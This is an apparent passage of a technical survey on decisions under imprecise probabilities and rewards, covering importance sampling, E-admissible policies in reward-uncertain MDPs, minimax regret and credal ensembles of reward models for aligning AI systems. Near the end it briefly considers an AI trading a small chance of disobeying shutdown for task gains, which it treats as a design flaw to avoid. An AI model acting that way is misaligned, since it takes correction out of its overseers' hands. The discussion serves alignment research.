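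They also construct a set of plausible distributions for which importance sampling never works. The agent draws numbers uniformly between 0 and 2. Each distribution in the set divides this range into an even number of equal pieces, spreads its probability evenly over half of them and gives the rest probability zero. However many numbers the agent draws, some distribution in the set gives probability zero to the pieces containing them. Every weight under that distribution is zero, so even an option that is always worth 1 has an estimated worst value of 0.

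Dividing by the sum of the weights, a common variant, corrects the estimate for that option but not for every option. Some distribution gives positive probability to the piece containing the lowest number drawn and zero probability to the pieces containing the other numbers drawn. An option worth half the number drawn then has an estimated worst value close to 0, although its true worst value is 0.25.

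### Checking and improving the estimate

Troffaes (2018), in *Imprecise Monte Carlo simulation and iterative importance sampling*, brackets the worst value across the models with two estimates. The agent finds the model that looks worst on one set of outcomes and records its value there, which is too low on average. It then values the same model on a fresh set of outcomes. This second estimate is too high on average, unless the model really is the worst. Repeating this many times gives a confidence interval. Troffaes also advises using the same random seed for every model, because independent errors make the minimum more likely to be an estimate that is too low by chance.

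His test problem has payoffs between −3 and 5 and a true lowest expected value of −0.6. With 128 draws from a central distribution, the effective sample size at the apparent worst distribution was only about 16. After 128 repetitions, the confidence interval ran from −0.56 to −0.20, which doesn't contain the right answer. But the agent could still find roughly the right distribution, so Troffaes moves the sampling there:

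1. Draw outcomes from some plausible distribution.
2. Reweight them to find the distribution that looks worst.
3. If the effective sample size there is close to the actual one, stop. Otherwise, draw new outcomes from that distribution and repeat.

In three rounds, the effective sample size rose from 2 to 124 to 128. The new confidence interval ran from −0.640 to −0.585, and the whole calculation took 161 seconds instead of 473.

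Troffaes, Fetz and Oberguggenberger show in *Iterative Importance Sampling for Estimating Expectation Bounds Under Partial Probability Specifications* that the procedure can fail when the sampling distribution covers the other distributions poorly. Bad estimates far from the current distribution can produce a false minimum, and the search may then cycle without converging. In *Improving the Convergence of Iterative Importance Sampling*, Fetz (2019) addresses this by combining the results of all the rounds so far, giving each more weight near the distribution it sampled from.

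In *Iterative importance sampling with Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling*, Raices Cruz, Lindström and colleagues (2022) extend the procedure to complex statistical models whose successive draws are correlated. They multiply the effective sample size by the fraction that remains after accounting for this correlation. If reweighting reduces 1,000 draws to 500 effective draws, and correlation reduces those to 40% of their number, the result is 200. When this figure is too low, the agent runs the sampler again.

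### Dividing a computing budget

When each model needs its own outcomes, the agent has to decide whether to spend its budget on more models or on more outcomes per model. Suppose it can afford 10 million outcomes for a menu of ten options. One number between 0 and 1 describes each model, and no option's value changes by more than that number does. Testing N evenly spaced midpoints gives δ = 1/(2N) and leaves 1,000,000/N outcomes per pair. With a 5% chance of failure, Hoeffding's inequality gives these results:

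| Models | Outcomes per pair | δ | τ | Largest true shortfall, 2δ + 4τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.126 |
| 40 | 25,000 | 0.0125 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.102 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.080 | 0.322 |

The best choice is about 35 models, but anything from 25 to 50 is almost as good. If we ignore the slowly changing logarithm, the bound is smallest at δ = τ with one uncertain number. With k uncertain numbers and a grid, it is smallest at δ = kτ, because reducing δ takes many more models as k grows. Halving the bound takes about 8 times the budget with one uncertain number and about 4,000 times with ten.

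The agent can do better by dividing the simulated outcomes unequally. With 40 models, it could first simulate 1,000 outcomes for each of the 400 pairs of an option and a model, which uses 4% of the budget. These estimates are all within 0.072 of the truth, with at most a 2.5% chance of failure. If they are, an option whose estimated shortfall under a model is more than 0.025 + 2 × 0.072 = 0.169 can't be within 2δ of the best option under that model, so the agent can stop simulating that pair. If this removes half of the pairs, the agent can simulate 48,000 new outcomes for each of the rest. With the other 2.5% chance of failure allowed for the new estimates, τ falls from 0.014 to 0.010 and the largest true shortfall falls from 0.081 to 0.067.

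## Admissible policies when rewards are imprecise

Until now, the agent could list all its options. When it faces a long series of decisions, its options are policies, each of which assigns an action to every state. With only 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ policies, about 95 trillion. The earlier linear programs compare an option with every other option, so they would need trillions of inequalities here. But the agent can find the admissible policies without listing the others, because it can check whether a policy is optimal by changing its action in one state at a time.

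### Policies and visit frequencies

A Markov decision process is the standard model of sequential decision problems. At each step, the agent observes the state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). It then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now, where γ < 1 is the discount factor. The value of a policy is its expected sum of discounted rewards.

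The reward function is often the hardest part of a Markov decision process to specify. As Regan and Boutilier explain in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), people have to put exact numbers on their preferences for every state and action. They may also confuse how good a state is in itself with how good the states after it are. An imprecise-reward Markov decision process therefore replaces the reward function r with a set R of plausible reward functions, usually a polytope. Each reward function in R defines a model, and all the models share the same transition probabilities.

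A policy's visit frequency f(s, a) is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, where a visit t steps in the future counts as γᵗ of a visit. The value of the policy is then

V = Σ f(s, a) · r(s, a), summed over all states and actions

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a gardening robot alternates between watering and mowing, starting with watering. Its frequency for watering is 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + …, which is 5.26, and its frequency for mowing is 0.9 times that, or 4.74. If watering gives a reward of x and mowing gives a reward of y, the policy has a value of 5.26x + 4.74y. A policy of only watering has a value of 10x. If the rewards are between 0 and 1, multiplying these values by 1 − γ puts them between 0 and 1 too.

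A policy's value is the weighted sum from earlier, with visit frequencies as the scores and rewards as the weights. The frequencies don't depend on the reward function, so the agent only has to calculate them once for each policy to value it under every reward function.

The agent can also test whether a policy is optimal under some plausible reward without comparing it with every other policy. It can instead check one-step changes, in which it takes a different action once and then returns to the policy. If every state has some chance of being the starting state, a policy is optimal exactly when no one-step change in any state improves it. The gain from each change is linear in the reward, so the agent can run the test as a single linear program. With 20 states and 5 actions, the program has 80 inequalities, one for each change, plus those that define R.

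### What "nondominated" means here

Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function in R. These are the E-admissible policies. The name is confusing because elsewhere "nondominated" means that no single rival beats the option, which would make it maximal. In the two-objective example with c = 0.45, C is maximal but is dominated by Regan and Boutilier's definition.

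The confusion matters little if the agent may randomise its actions. The possible visit frequencies then form a convex set, and if R is a polytope, the two rules agree by the earlier minimax argument. They can disagree if R has gaps or if the agent must use deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

### Searching for witnesses

To find the E-admissible policies, Regan and Boutilier developed an algorithm called πWitness. It keeps a list of policies and looks for rewards under which something beats the whole list:

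1. Pick any reward function in R, find the best policy for it and put that policy on the list.
2. Take a policy from the list whose one-step changes the agent hasn't examined yet.
3. For each change, solve a linear program to find the reward in R that gives the changed policy its largest lead over every policy on the list.
4. If this lead is positive, the list is missing a policy. Find the best policy for that reward, add it to the list and repeat step 3 for the same change.
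5. Stop after examining every one-step change to every policy on the list.

The algorithm doesn't stop too soon. Suppose a missing policy is better than everything on the list under some plausible reward r. Then the best policy on the list under r isn't optimal, so some one-step change improves it, and the changed policy beats the whole list under r. Step 3 would have found a reward like this. The agent never has to repeat a failed search, because adding policies to the list only makes the list harder to beat.

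To run the algorithm on the two-objective example, we treat the example as a process with one state, one step and the actions A, B and C. With c = 0.55 and a starting weight of w = 0.6, A is best, so the agent's list starts with A. Changing A to B gives the largest lead at w = 0.3, so the agent adds B. Changing A to C gives a lead of 0.05 over both A and B at w = 0.5, so it adds C. No other change beats the actions on the list, so the agent stops with all three. At c = 0.45, the best lead for C is −0.05, so the agent never adds it.

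The definition counts a policy as admissible if it ties for best, but the search requires it to be strictly better than the alternatives. The search may therefore miss policies that only ever tie for best, such as C at c = 0.5.

### How many policies are admissible

The number of linear programs is roughly the number of policies on the final list times the number of state-action pairs, so the running time depends heavily on how many policies are admissible. In Regan and Boutilier's tests with rewards that depended on only two yes-or-no features of the state, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of admissible policies only from 3.5 to 11.

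The number of uncertain reward parameters mattered much more. These are averages over 20 random processes with 64 states:

| Reward parameters | Policies found | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Each yes-or-no feature has two parameters here, one for each answer. Only their difference affects which policy is best, since adding the same amount to both raises the value of every policy equally. The last row therefore has only four numbers that affect the choice of policy.

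### Minimax regret with an incomplete list

Regan and Boutilier wanted the list so they could apply another decision rule, minimax regret. A policy's regret under a reward function is how far its value falls below that of the best policy under that function. Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret over R is smallest. At c = 0.55, the largest regret is 0.4 for A and B but 0.15 for C, so the rule picks C.

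Minimax regret avoids two of the earlier objections to Γ-maximin because it doesn't depend on the choice of zero points and is less cautious. The models still need a common unit. In Bradley's example of the unknown coin, the bet on one head can fall short of the alternative by at most a penny, while the alternative, a bet on ten heads with a penny added, can fall short by about 69 pence. Minimax regret therefore picks the bet on one head.

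Xu and Mannor (2009) proved that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. A list of the E-admissible policies helps because regret under any plausible reward is measured against the best policy for that reward, which is on the list. The agent can find the largest regret of any policy by solving one small linear program for each policy on the list. On random processes with 3 to 7 states, this was about ten times as fast as an earlier method that didn't use the list.

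When the full list is too long, the agent can use part of it. Let ε be the most that it could lose, under any plausible reward, by having only the policies on the partial list instead of all policies. Regan and Boutilier prove two bounds:

- The minimax regret calculated from the partial list is too low by at most ε.
- The true largest regret of the policy chosen this way is at most 2ε above the smallest possible.

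We can improve the second bound to ε. The chosen policy's largest regret, measured against the partial list, is at most the true minimax regret, because removing policies from the comparison cannot increase regret. Restoring the missing policies raises the best available value by at most ε under every reward, so it raises the chosen policy's largest regret by at most ε.

A partial list of admissible policies can be enough to approximate minimax regret closely. Regan and Boutilier tested processes with 128 and 256 states, 5 actions and six reward parameters. They always looked first at changes to the policies that had improved the list most. With 300 policies for the smaller processes and 500 for the larger ones, the error in minimax regret was below 2%. Finding the policies took less than one hour for the smaller processes and less than two for the larger ones, but the agent only has to do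 this once. It could then calculate minimax regret in under half a second.

### Knowing the error before the list is complete

πWitness doesn't tell the agent how large ε is if it stops early. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011), solve this with an anytime algorithm, meaning one that the agent can stop at any point and still get a usable answer.

The algorithm divides R into regions according to which policy on the list is best. Within a region, the value of that policy is linear in the reward, while the best possible value is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. The difference between them is convex too, so it is largest at a corner of the region. This leads to the following procedure:

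1. Find the corners of all the regions.
2. At each corner, find the optimal policy and calculate how much better it is than the policies on the list.
3. Add the optimal policy from the corner with the largest error, and update the regions.
4. Stop when no corner has an error above the agent's threshold.

After every round, the agent knows its worst possible loss, which is ε, the largest error at any corner. Suppose c = 0.505 and the list contains A and B. Their regions meet at w = 0.5, so the corners are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The error is 0.005 at w = 0.5 and zero at the other two corners. An agent with a threshold of 0.01 therefore stops without adding C, and loses at most 0.005 at any plausible weight.

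In tests with 128 states, 500 policies reduced the error to below 1% of its initial value, and 2,000 reduced it to nearly 0.1%. The algorithm was faster than πWitness on small problems, but its advantage shrank as the number of reward parameters grew. One difficulty is that the number of corners can grow exponentially. In the earlier example with twenty objectives and a specialist for each, the specialists' regions together have over a million corners.

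Regan and Boutilier also applied the algorithm to a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as handwashing. The process has 3,012 state-action pairs and twelve uncertain reward parameters, such as the penalty for an intrusive prompt. To keep each calculation of minimax regret under a second, they started with less than 5% of the admissible policies. The system then asks a caregiver yes-or-no questions about the rewards.

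Each answer shrinks R, which can make policies inadmissible but never makes a new one admissible. The agent can therefore remove those policies from its list and add others it had left out. With a fixed list, the bound on the agent's regret stopped improving after about 40 questions, at 18% of its initial value. When the agent updated the list between questions, it found the optimal policy after about 60 questions.

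### Moving between neighbouring regions

The linear programs in πWitness grow with each new policy because they contain an inequality for every policy found so far. Oh and Kim (2011), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, avoid this by using the inequalities for one-step changes, which describe the whole region of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The agent looks for a reward just across each face of the region, finds the best policy there and continues until it has no new regions to explore. The work for each region doesn't depend on how many policies the agent has found, so the total time grows only in proportion to the number of policies.

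Even so, a complete list can be too long, so Oh and Kim also tested an approximate version. It picks a random line through R and collects the policies from every region that the line crosses, then repeats this with new lines. The table compares it with a πWitness search, where both searches stopped early, once the error in minimax regret fell below 5%.

| States | Reward dimensions | All admissible policies | Random lines | πWitness |
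|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3 | 716 | 3 s, 155 policies | 109 s, 71 policies |
| 64 | 3 | 1,252 | 22 s, 442 policies | 357 s, 50 policies |
| 64 | 4 | 10,697 | 26 s, 730 policies | 243 s, 72 policies |

The random-lines method was about 9 to 34 times as fast, but it needed more policies for the same accuracy because it didn't search for the most useful ones first. If the agent will use the list of policies many times, spending longer to compute a shorter list may be worthwhile.

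### Directed search and random rewards

An agent could instead draw reward functions from R at random and find the best policy for each. This is simpler, but in the earlier example with twenty objectives, the agent needs about 1.6 million uniform draws for a 95% chance of finding a given specialist. πWitness finds all twenty specialists and the safe option with fewer than 500 linear programs, because each program solves for the weights that most favour a missing option.

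A completed search also proves that no policy on the list can be improved upon, which random sampling can't do. But the proof requires a reward set defined by linear inequalities, known transition probabilities and an exact solution to each decision process. If the agent has only a simulator, or is also unsure how its actions affect the world, it may have to sample.

### Sampling when transitions are uncertain too

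Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2013), in *Regret based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, let both the rewards and the transition probabilities vary. They draw a finite set of complete models and look for the policy whose maximum regret over the sample is smallest. A policy's visit frequencies therefore differ between models, so its value involves products of unknowns. They replace these products with linear approximations, which adds an error they can bound.

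*Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2017) uses only a few models because this optimisation is slow. It draws a larger set and keeps the models whose optimal policies differ most. On a 4 × 4 grid, 15 models chosen this way were enough to bring the resulting policy's largest regret on 250 models within 10% of its regret on the sample. However, the 15 came from the same 250, so this wasn't an independent test.

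Ahmed and colleagues could have calculated a sufficient sample size in advance, but considered the available formulas too conservative. They estimate the error afterwards instead:

1. Draw several separate samples, find the best policy for each and average the regrets that these policies achieve on their own samples.
2. Choose one of the policies and calculate its regret on a much larger sample.
3. Take the difference between the two figures as the estimated gap between this policy and the best one.

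With 15 models, the gap was below 0.1, while the regret was nearly 2. This method comes from problems where the goal is an average. When the goal is to limit the largest regret, both figures tend to be too low, because each sample may leave out the worst model. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that the policy is nearly optimal over the full set. The agent can get a clearer guarantee by fixing the policy and testing it on 250 fresh models. It can then be 95% confident that at most about 1.2% of models give a larger regret than the largest in the test, but it doesn't know how much larger.

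If the agent solves the sampled problem exactly, each regret in step 1 is also a lower bound on the true minimax regret, since adding models can't reduce the minimax regret. The agent can therefore get a tighter bound by using the highest of these regrets instead of the average.

The 2017 paper also tests a faster method, which starts with a random policy and improves it one time step at a time. On a disaster-rescue problem with 100 states, this method took about five and a half minutes and reached a regret of 1.41. The direct optimisation had reached 1.43 after an hour and had not finished.

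### Covering sets for many objectives

Multi-objective reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error and receive a separate reward for each objective. *From Intents to Actions* (2026) defines the convex coverage set as the Pareto-optimal outcomes that are best under some weighting of the objectives. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Apart from some ties, the policies in the coverage set are the E-admissible ones for an agent that considers every weight vector plausible. If c = 0.45 and the agent does not randomise, C is Pareto optimal but not in the coverage set.

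The coverage set may include policies that an agent doesn't need if it accepts only some weights. The agent can use linear programs to remove them.

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) shows how to find every Pareto-optimal policy when the transition probabilities are known. The expected scores of all the policies form a polytope whose corners belong to deterministic policies. Except in rare special cases, the policies at neighbouring corners differ in the action for only one state. The agent can therefore solve the process once for an arbitrary weighting of the objectives, then move from corner to corner by checking policies that differ in a single state. In the paper's example, which has three objectives, five states and five actions, each of the 3,125 deterministic policies has only 20 others to check. The search takes one round for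 each Pareto-optimal corner, so it can still be slow if there are many.

Learning methods can handle more objectives. *C-MORL* (2024), tested with up to nine objectives, first trains a few policies for fixed preferences and then extends them into sparsely covered parts of the Pareto front. Under certain conditions, the policies it derives are guaranteed to be Pareto optimal, but this alone doesn't ensure that it finds a good policy for every weighting of the objectives.

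Recent work has looked for small sets of policies that do offer this. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026), which is about training language models for several objectives, calls such a set a portfolio. For every weight vector, a portfolio must contain a policy whose value is at least

(1 − ε) × (the best possible value) − δ

When ε = 0, the agent never loses more than δ by choosing from the portfolio. In the two-objective example with c = 0.55 and weights from 0.3 to 0.7, the agent needs all three options for δ = 0, but A and B are enough for δ = 0.05, and C alone is enough for δ = 0.15. The one-policy portfolio with the smallest possible δ is the minimax-regret policy, so portfolios offer compromises between that policy and the full list.

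*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) applies the same idea to a family of averages that runs from the ordinary mean to the minimum. These averages cover some preferences that a weighted sum can't represent. For instance, if the agent cares only about its lowest-scoring objective, C is the best of the three options even at c = 0.45, because A and B each score 0 on one objective.

Another approach is to train one policy that takes the weights as an input, as in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026). The agent then doesn't need to store a list of policies, but it also can't look up which ones are admissible. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) keeps a small set of policies and evaluates it under a target distribution of preferences. This is reasonable if the distribution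 describes the people who will use the system. But, as with the specialists, the average loss can be tiny even when the loss under rare preferences is large.

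## When the sample is a learned ensemble of objectives

So far the agent has known which models are plausible, even when it could test only some of them. But many AI systems have to learn their objectives from people's choices. Developers can train several reward models on the same choices and treat this ensemble as a sample of plausible utility functions. Its members tend to resemble each other, though, and may agree where other functions that fit the choices equally well would disagree.

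### Reward models as a sample

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe the usual way to align a language model with people's preferences. The language model writes pairs of answers, and people choose the better answer in each pair. Developers then train a reward model, which gives every answer a score, to predict these choices. A common formula for the probability that someone chooses x over y is

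1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

where r is the score. If x leads by 1, the model predicts that people choose it 73% of the time, and if x leads by 2, 88% of the time.

Many reward functions can predict the same choices about equally well, and each is a plausible utility function. Developers who train five reward models from different starting points therefore have a sample of five. An agent can apply E-admissibility to this sample as before.

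The earlier guarantees are weaker for a learned ensemble. If every sampled model is plausible, the only error sampling can introduce is to omit admissible actions. A badly trained reward model may not be plausible, so it could also add inadmissible ones. The sample sizes for random draws assumed that the agent had chosen the distribution. Training from random starting points also produces a distribution over reward models, but it may give almost no probability to large parts of the plausible set.

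### A unanimous ensemble

Suppose a reward model scores each option at a·s₁ + b·s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the option's scores on two objectives and training adjusts a and b. In every training pair, one option is better by 0.5 on both objectives, and people choose it 88% of the time. The model predicts that rate if it scores the better option 2 points higher, so any a and b that add up to 4 fit the data perfectly.

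Three members start from the same pretrained model with small random changes, which set a − b to 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. In every training pair, the two options differ by the same amount on both objectives, so each step of gradient descent changes a and b equally. Training brings a + b to 4 but never changes a − b. Options A and B from the two-objective example are now worth a and b.

| Reward function | Value of A | Value of B | Weight on objective 1 |
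|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.55 |
| Member 2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Member 3 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.65 |
| Not in the ensemble | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

All three members prefer A, but the last function, which makes the same prediction for every training pair, prefers B. More comparisons of the same kind, or more members from the same starting point, would not reveal this false unanimity. Even if each member were equally likely to start with a − b above or below zero, five members would all agree one time in 16. The developers could learn much more by asking people to choose between A and B.

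### Errors that all members share

A shared architecture can have the same effect as a shared starting point. If no member of the ensemble can represent two objectives that are worth little unless both are met, every member will assign the wrong utility to options that meet only one.

Labelling errors cause a different problem. Suppose labellers can't check the facts in two answers, so they choose the one that sounds more confident. Every well-trained ensemble member then rewards confidence, as does every other function that fits the data. If a function counts as plausible only when it fits the data, the plausible set excludes the function the developers wanted. Even a perfect sample from this set would be misleading, so the developers need better data.

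Shared errors also limit what developers gain by adding members. Suppose each of five members has a 20% chance of ranking a harmful answer above a harmless one. If their errors are independent, all five make this mistake 0.03% of the time. But if half of each member's errors come from bad labels that mislead every member, all the members are wrong together at least 10% of the time, no matter how many there are.

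### Defining plausible models by their fit

Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, start by defining which models are plausible and then train an ensemble to cover them. The likelihood L(h) of a model h is the probability that it gives to the observed data. Its relative likelihood compares this with the likelihood of the best-fitting model:

γ(h) = L(h) / L(best-fitting model)

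A model is plausible if γ(h) is at least α, a threshold between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. For example, if a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses, the best estimate of its probability of heads is 0.6. The hypothesis that the coin is fair has a relative likelihood of 0.82, so it is plausible at α = 0.8 but not at α = 0.9.

We can define plausible utility functions in the same way. Suppose someone chooses between A and B ten times and picks A six times. Let A and B again have values w and 1 − w, and let the probability of picking A be 1/(1 + e^(−5(2w − 1))). The best-fitting weight is 0.54. At α = 0.2, every weight from 0.43 to 0.66 is plausible, so both A and B are E-admissible. But this likelihood has only one peak, so five fully trained ensemble members would all end up at 0.54 and prefer A.

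Löhr and colleagues observe that neural networks in ordinary ensembles also tend to cluster around the best fit. They spread the members out as follows:

1. Train one classifier fully, as an estimate of the best-fitting model.
2. Give the other members targets for their relative likelihood, evenly spaced from α upwards. With five members and α = 0.2, the targets are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for the four members that are not fully trained.
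3. Make each of these members start out almost certain of one class, by adding 100 to that class's score in the last layer. Different members start with different classes.
4. Train each member until it reaches its target, then stop.

For a new input, the members' lowest and highest probabilities for each class are the endpoints of an interval. The credal set contains every distribution whose class probabilities all lie within these intervals.

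Varying the starting points matters as much as stopping early. In the example with ten choices, a member that starts near w = 0 and stops at a relative likelihood of 0.2 ends at w = 0.43, while one that starts near 1 ends at 0.66. Together with the best fit of 0.54, these two members give the right E-admissible options at both c = 0.45 and c = 0.55. If both had started near 1, the ensemble would have missed B.

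### How often the sets contain the truth

Coverage is the share of test cases in which the predicted set contains the true distribution. Löhr and colleagues measured it on data that many people had labelled, treating the share of people who chose each label as the true distribution. In ChaosNLI, 100 people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. CIFAR-10 contains pictures of ten kinds of object, and QualityMRI contains radiologists' ratings of scans. The table compares ensembles of 20 members.

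| Dataset | Coverage at α = 0.2 | Average interval width | Coverage of an ordinary ensemble | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 85% | 0.69 | 45% | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 0.23 | 45% | 0.04 |
| QualityMRI | 80% | 0.74 | 36% | 0.39 |

The higher coverage comes largely from wider intervals, and an interval of width 0.69 barely constrains a probability. At α = 0.8, the new method covers 41% of ChaosNLI cases with an average width of 0.37, which is about as good as the ordinary ensemble. So on this dataset, the new method's advantage is that users can choose a larger set when they need one, which an ordinary ensemble doesn't let them do.

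Coverage also depends on which distributions the credal set includes besides the members' own predictions. When it includes only mixtures of those predictions, rather than every distribution within the intervals, an ordinary ensemble's coverage falls from 45% to 30% on ChaosNLI and to zero on CIFAR-10. But the intervals may include distributions that no plausible model or mixture of plausible models gives, so an agent that relies on them could permit a forbidden option.

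The experiments also may not follow the definition closely. One CIFAR-10 member at α = 0.2 classified only 49% of test images correctly, compared with about 94% for the fully trained model. The definition multiplies the probabilities of all 50,000 training images, so a relative likelihood of 0.2 allows the log-likelihood to fall by only 1.6 in total. Such a poor classifier should be far outside this limit. The experiments probably applied the thresholds to the average likelihood per image, which makes the plausible set much larger.

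On ChaosNLI, the results changed little once the ensemble had about 20 members. The number of members needed to approximate the plausible set accurately is still an open question.

### Credal sets from one trained model

Training 20 copies of a very large model is rarely practical. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) uses only one. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The method adds the same constant to one class's logit for every input, and increases the constant until the likelihood of the data falls to α times its maximum. The adjusted model gives the highest plausible probability of that class for any new input. Lowering the logit in the same way gives the lowest. With ten classes, this takes 20 small optimisation problems and no retraining.

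On CIFAR-10, training the single network took 36 minutes, while a ten-member ensemble took 3.5 hours with the relative-likelihood method and almost 6 hours with ordinary training. When high coverage was required, the single-model method gave smaller sets than the relative-likelihood ensemble. Hofman and colleagues applied the single-model method to TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tabular data, and to CLIP, which matches images with text. If the original training data are unavailable, as with CLIP, they calculate the likelihood on data from the new task.

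The single model was worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Its uncertainty was higher for a photo of a house number than for a CIFAR-10 image in 89% of comparisons, against 96% for an ordinary ensemble. One possible reason is that the method changes a class's logit by the same amount for every input, so it can't represent a model that makes the same predictions as the trained one on familiar images but different predictions on unusual ones.

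### From sets of predictions to sets of utilities

Both methods produce sets of predictions, and neither paper tests reward models. But a reward model trained on pairs is also a kind of classifier, since it predicts which of two options a person will choose. Developers could therefore use either method to find a range of probabilities for each pair. In the example with ten choices, the range for picking A over B is 32% to 84%.

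Such ranges, if accurate, are enough for maximality, which rejects an option only if, under every plausible model, people are more likely than not to choose the same rival over it. They are not enough for E-admissibility, because they don't record which probabilities come from the same model. At c = 0.45, for example, developers couldn't tell from the ranges that C has no witness. To apply E-admissibility, they have to keep the reward models, or at least the models' value vectors.

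Developers also need to know which directions to spread the members in. A classifier with three classes has three obvious extremes to start from, but utility functions have no such list unless the developers know which objectives might matter. If they do, they can fix the unanimous ensemble by starting one member at a = 4 and b = 0, and another at a = 0 and b = 4. Both members fit the data perfectly but disagree about A and B. Stopping early wouldn't have helped, because it changes how well a member fits but not a − b. A version of the single-model method would help, because raising a and lowering b by the same amount never reduces the likelihood, which shows that the data don't determine the trade-off.

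Good coverage on test data may not carry over to the options that an agent faces. An agent looking for the highest reward will often find options unlike any in the training data, and functions that fit the training data equally well can disagree most about these. To use the earlier error bounds, developers would need to know that every plausible utility function is close to some member of the ensemble on the options the agent faces. They would also have to justify a common unit of utility. The formula for predicting choices provides one, but that unit depends on how consistently people choose, so someone who chooses more erratically seems to care less about everything.

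Relative likelihood also measures ignorance, so the plausible set shrinks as data accumulate. If the person picks A over B in 600 of 1,000 choices, the plausible weights at α = 0.2 range only from 0.53 to 0.55, and B is no longer admissible. This makes sense if the person has one utility function and sometimes makes mistakes. But if the data come from 1,000 people, of whom 600 firmly prefer A and 400 firmly prefer B, the narrow range describes a trade-off that perhaps none of them accepts.

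### Preferences hidden by forced choices

Benavoli and colleagues argue that the usual training data hide incomplete preferences, because people must always choose one of two answers. Someone who can't compare the answers may choose one today and the other tomorrow. A system that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the reversal as a mistake.

They propose letting people select more than one option and learning several utility functions from the selections. In one of their examples, a person has two utility functions. One option is worth 9.1 under the first and 8.88 under the second, and another is worth 9.47 and 3.05, so she selects both. A third is worth 7.25 and 1.79, so she rejects it when the second option is available. From 100 such selections, their algorithm recovered both functions, up to changes that preserve each function's ranking of the options. E-admissibility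 depends only on these rankings, but applying a tolerance requires more information.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which an assistant learned a person's utility function from 30 noisy comparisons. They found that an assistant that kept only its best estimate never handed a decision back to the person, and concluded that assistants should represent their uncertainty. But they assumed that the person has one utility function, and a probability distribution over utility functions would be enough to represent uncertainty about it. The case for a set of objectives therefore depends on the argument about forced choices.

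A practical difficulty with that argument is that people may select both options for other reasons. Benavoli and colleagues describe a person with one utility function who selects both whenever the difference is too small to notice. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) doubts that most respondents could reliably distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones, or from options they know too little about. Developers could rely on a few experts who can, but Wang worries that the experts wouldn't represent everyone else. Looking at many selections together is a partial solution. If the person selects both options even when they differ greatly on some objective, a failure to notice small differences is a poor explanation.

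To get an AI system to accept being shut down, Benavoli and colleagues recommend giving shutdown instructions absolute priority over other tasks. An ordinary reward model can only approximate this priority with a large penalty for disobedience, and a small enough chance of disobeying would still be worth taking if it helped with the task. An ensemble of such models has the same limitation.

### An ensemble for recognising hard choices

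Wang calls a choice hard if the options are incomparable, like the careers in the military and the priesthood in the earlier example. Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't recognise hard choices. An agent that maximises a weighted sum always finds one option better or the two equal. Finding the Pareto-optimal options doesn't identify hard choices either, because a choice between two such options can be easy. For example, preventing an atrocity and eating a piece of cake are both Pareto optimal, since each is better in one respect.

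According to Wang, this matters because ethicists could agree completely about values and still hold that no exact set of weights is correct. An agent with exact weights would then be misaligned with all of those ethicists. People may also reasonably distrust an agent that never finds any choice hard.

The proposed solution is an ensemble of reward models with slightly different weights, each representing a permissible way to trade off the objectives. If all the models rank the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If they all rate the options as equal, the agent is indifferent. If different models rank different options highest, the choice is hard. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one.

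For two options, this is E-admissibility applied to a finite sample, so the result depends on which members the ensemble contains. Suppose every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is permissible, but the ensemble contains only 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The ensemble correctly classifies the choice between A and B as hard, even if we make A better by 0.05. But if we make A better by 0.2, all three members rank A higher, although B is still better by 0.2 at w = 0.3. An ensemble of similar models therefore makes the agent treat some hard choices as easy. Two members at the extreme points, 0.3 and 0.7, would correctly classify every choice between two options.

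The claim that optimisers can't recognise hard choices is too strong. An agent can use the earlier linear programs to check whether each of two options is best at some permissible weights, and solving a linear program is a form of optimisation. An agent can't recognise a hard choice if it has only a single set of weights, or if its weights have no limits.

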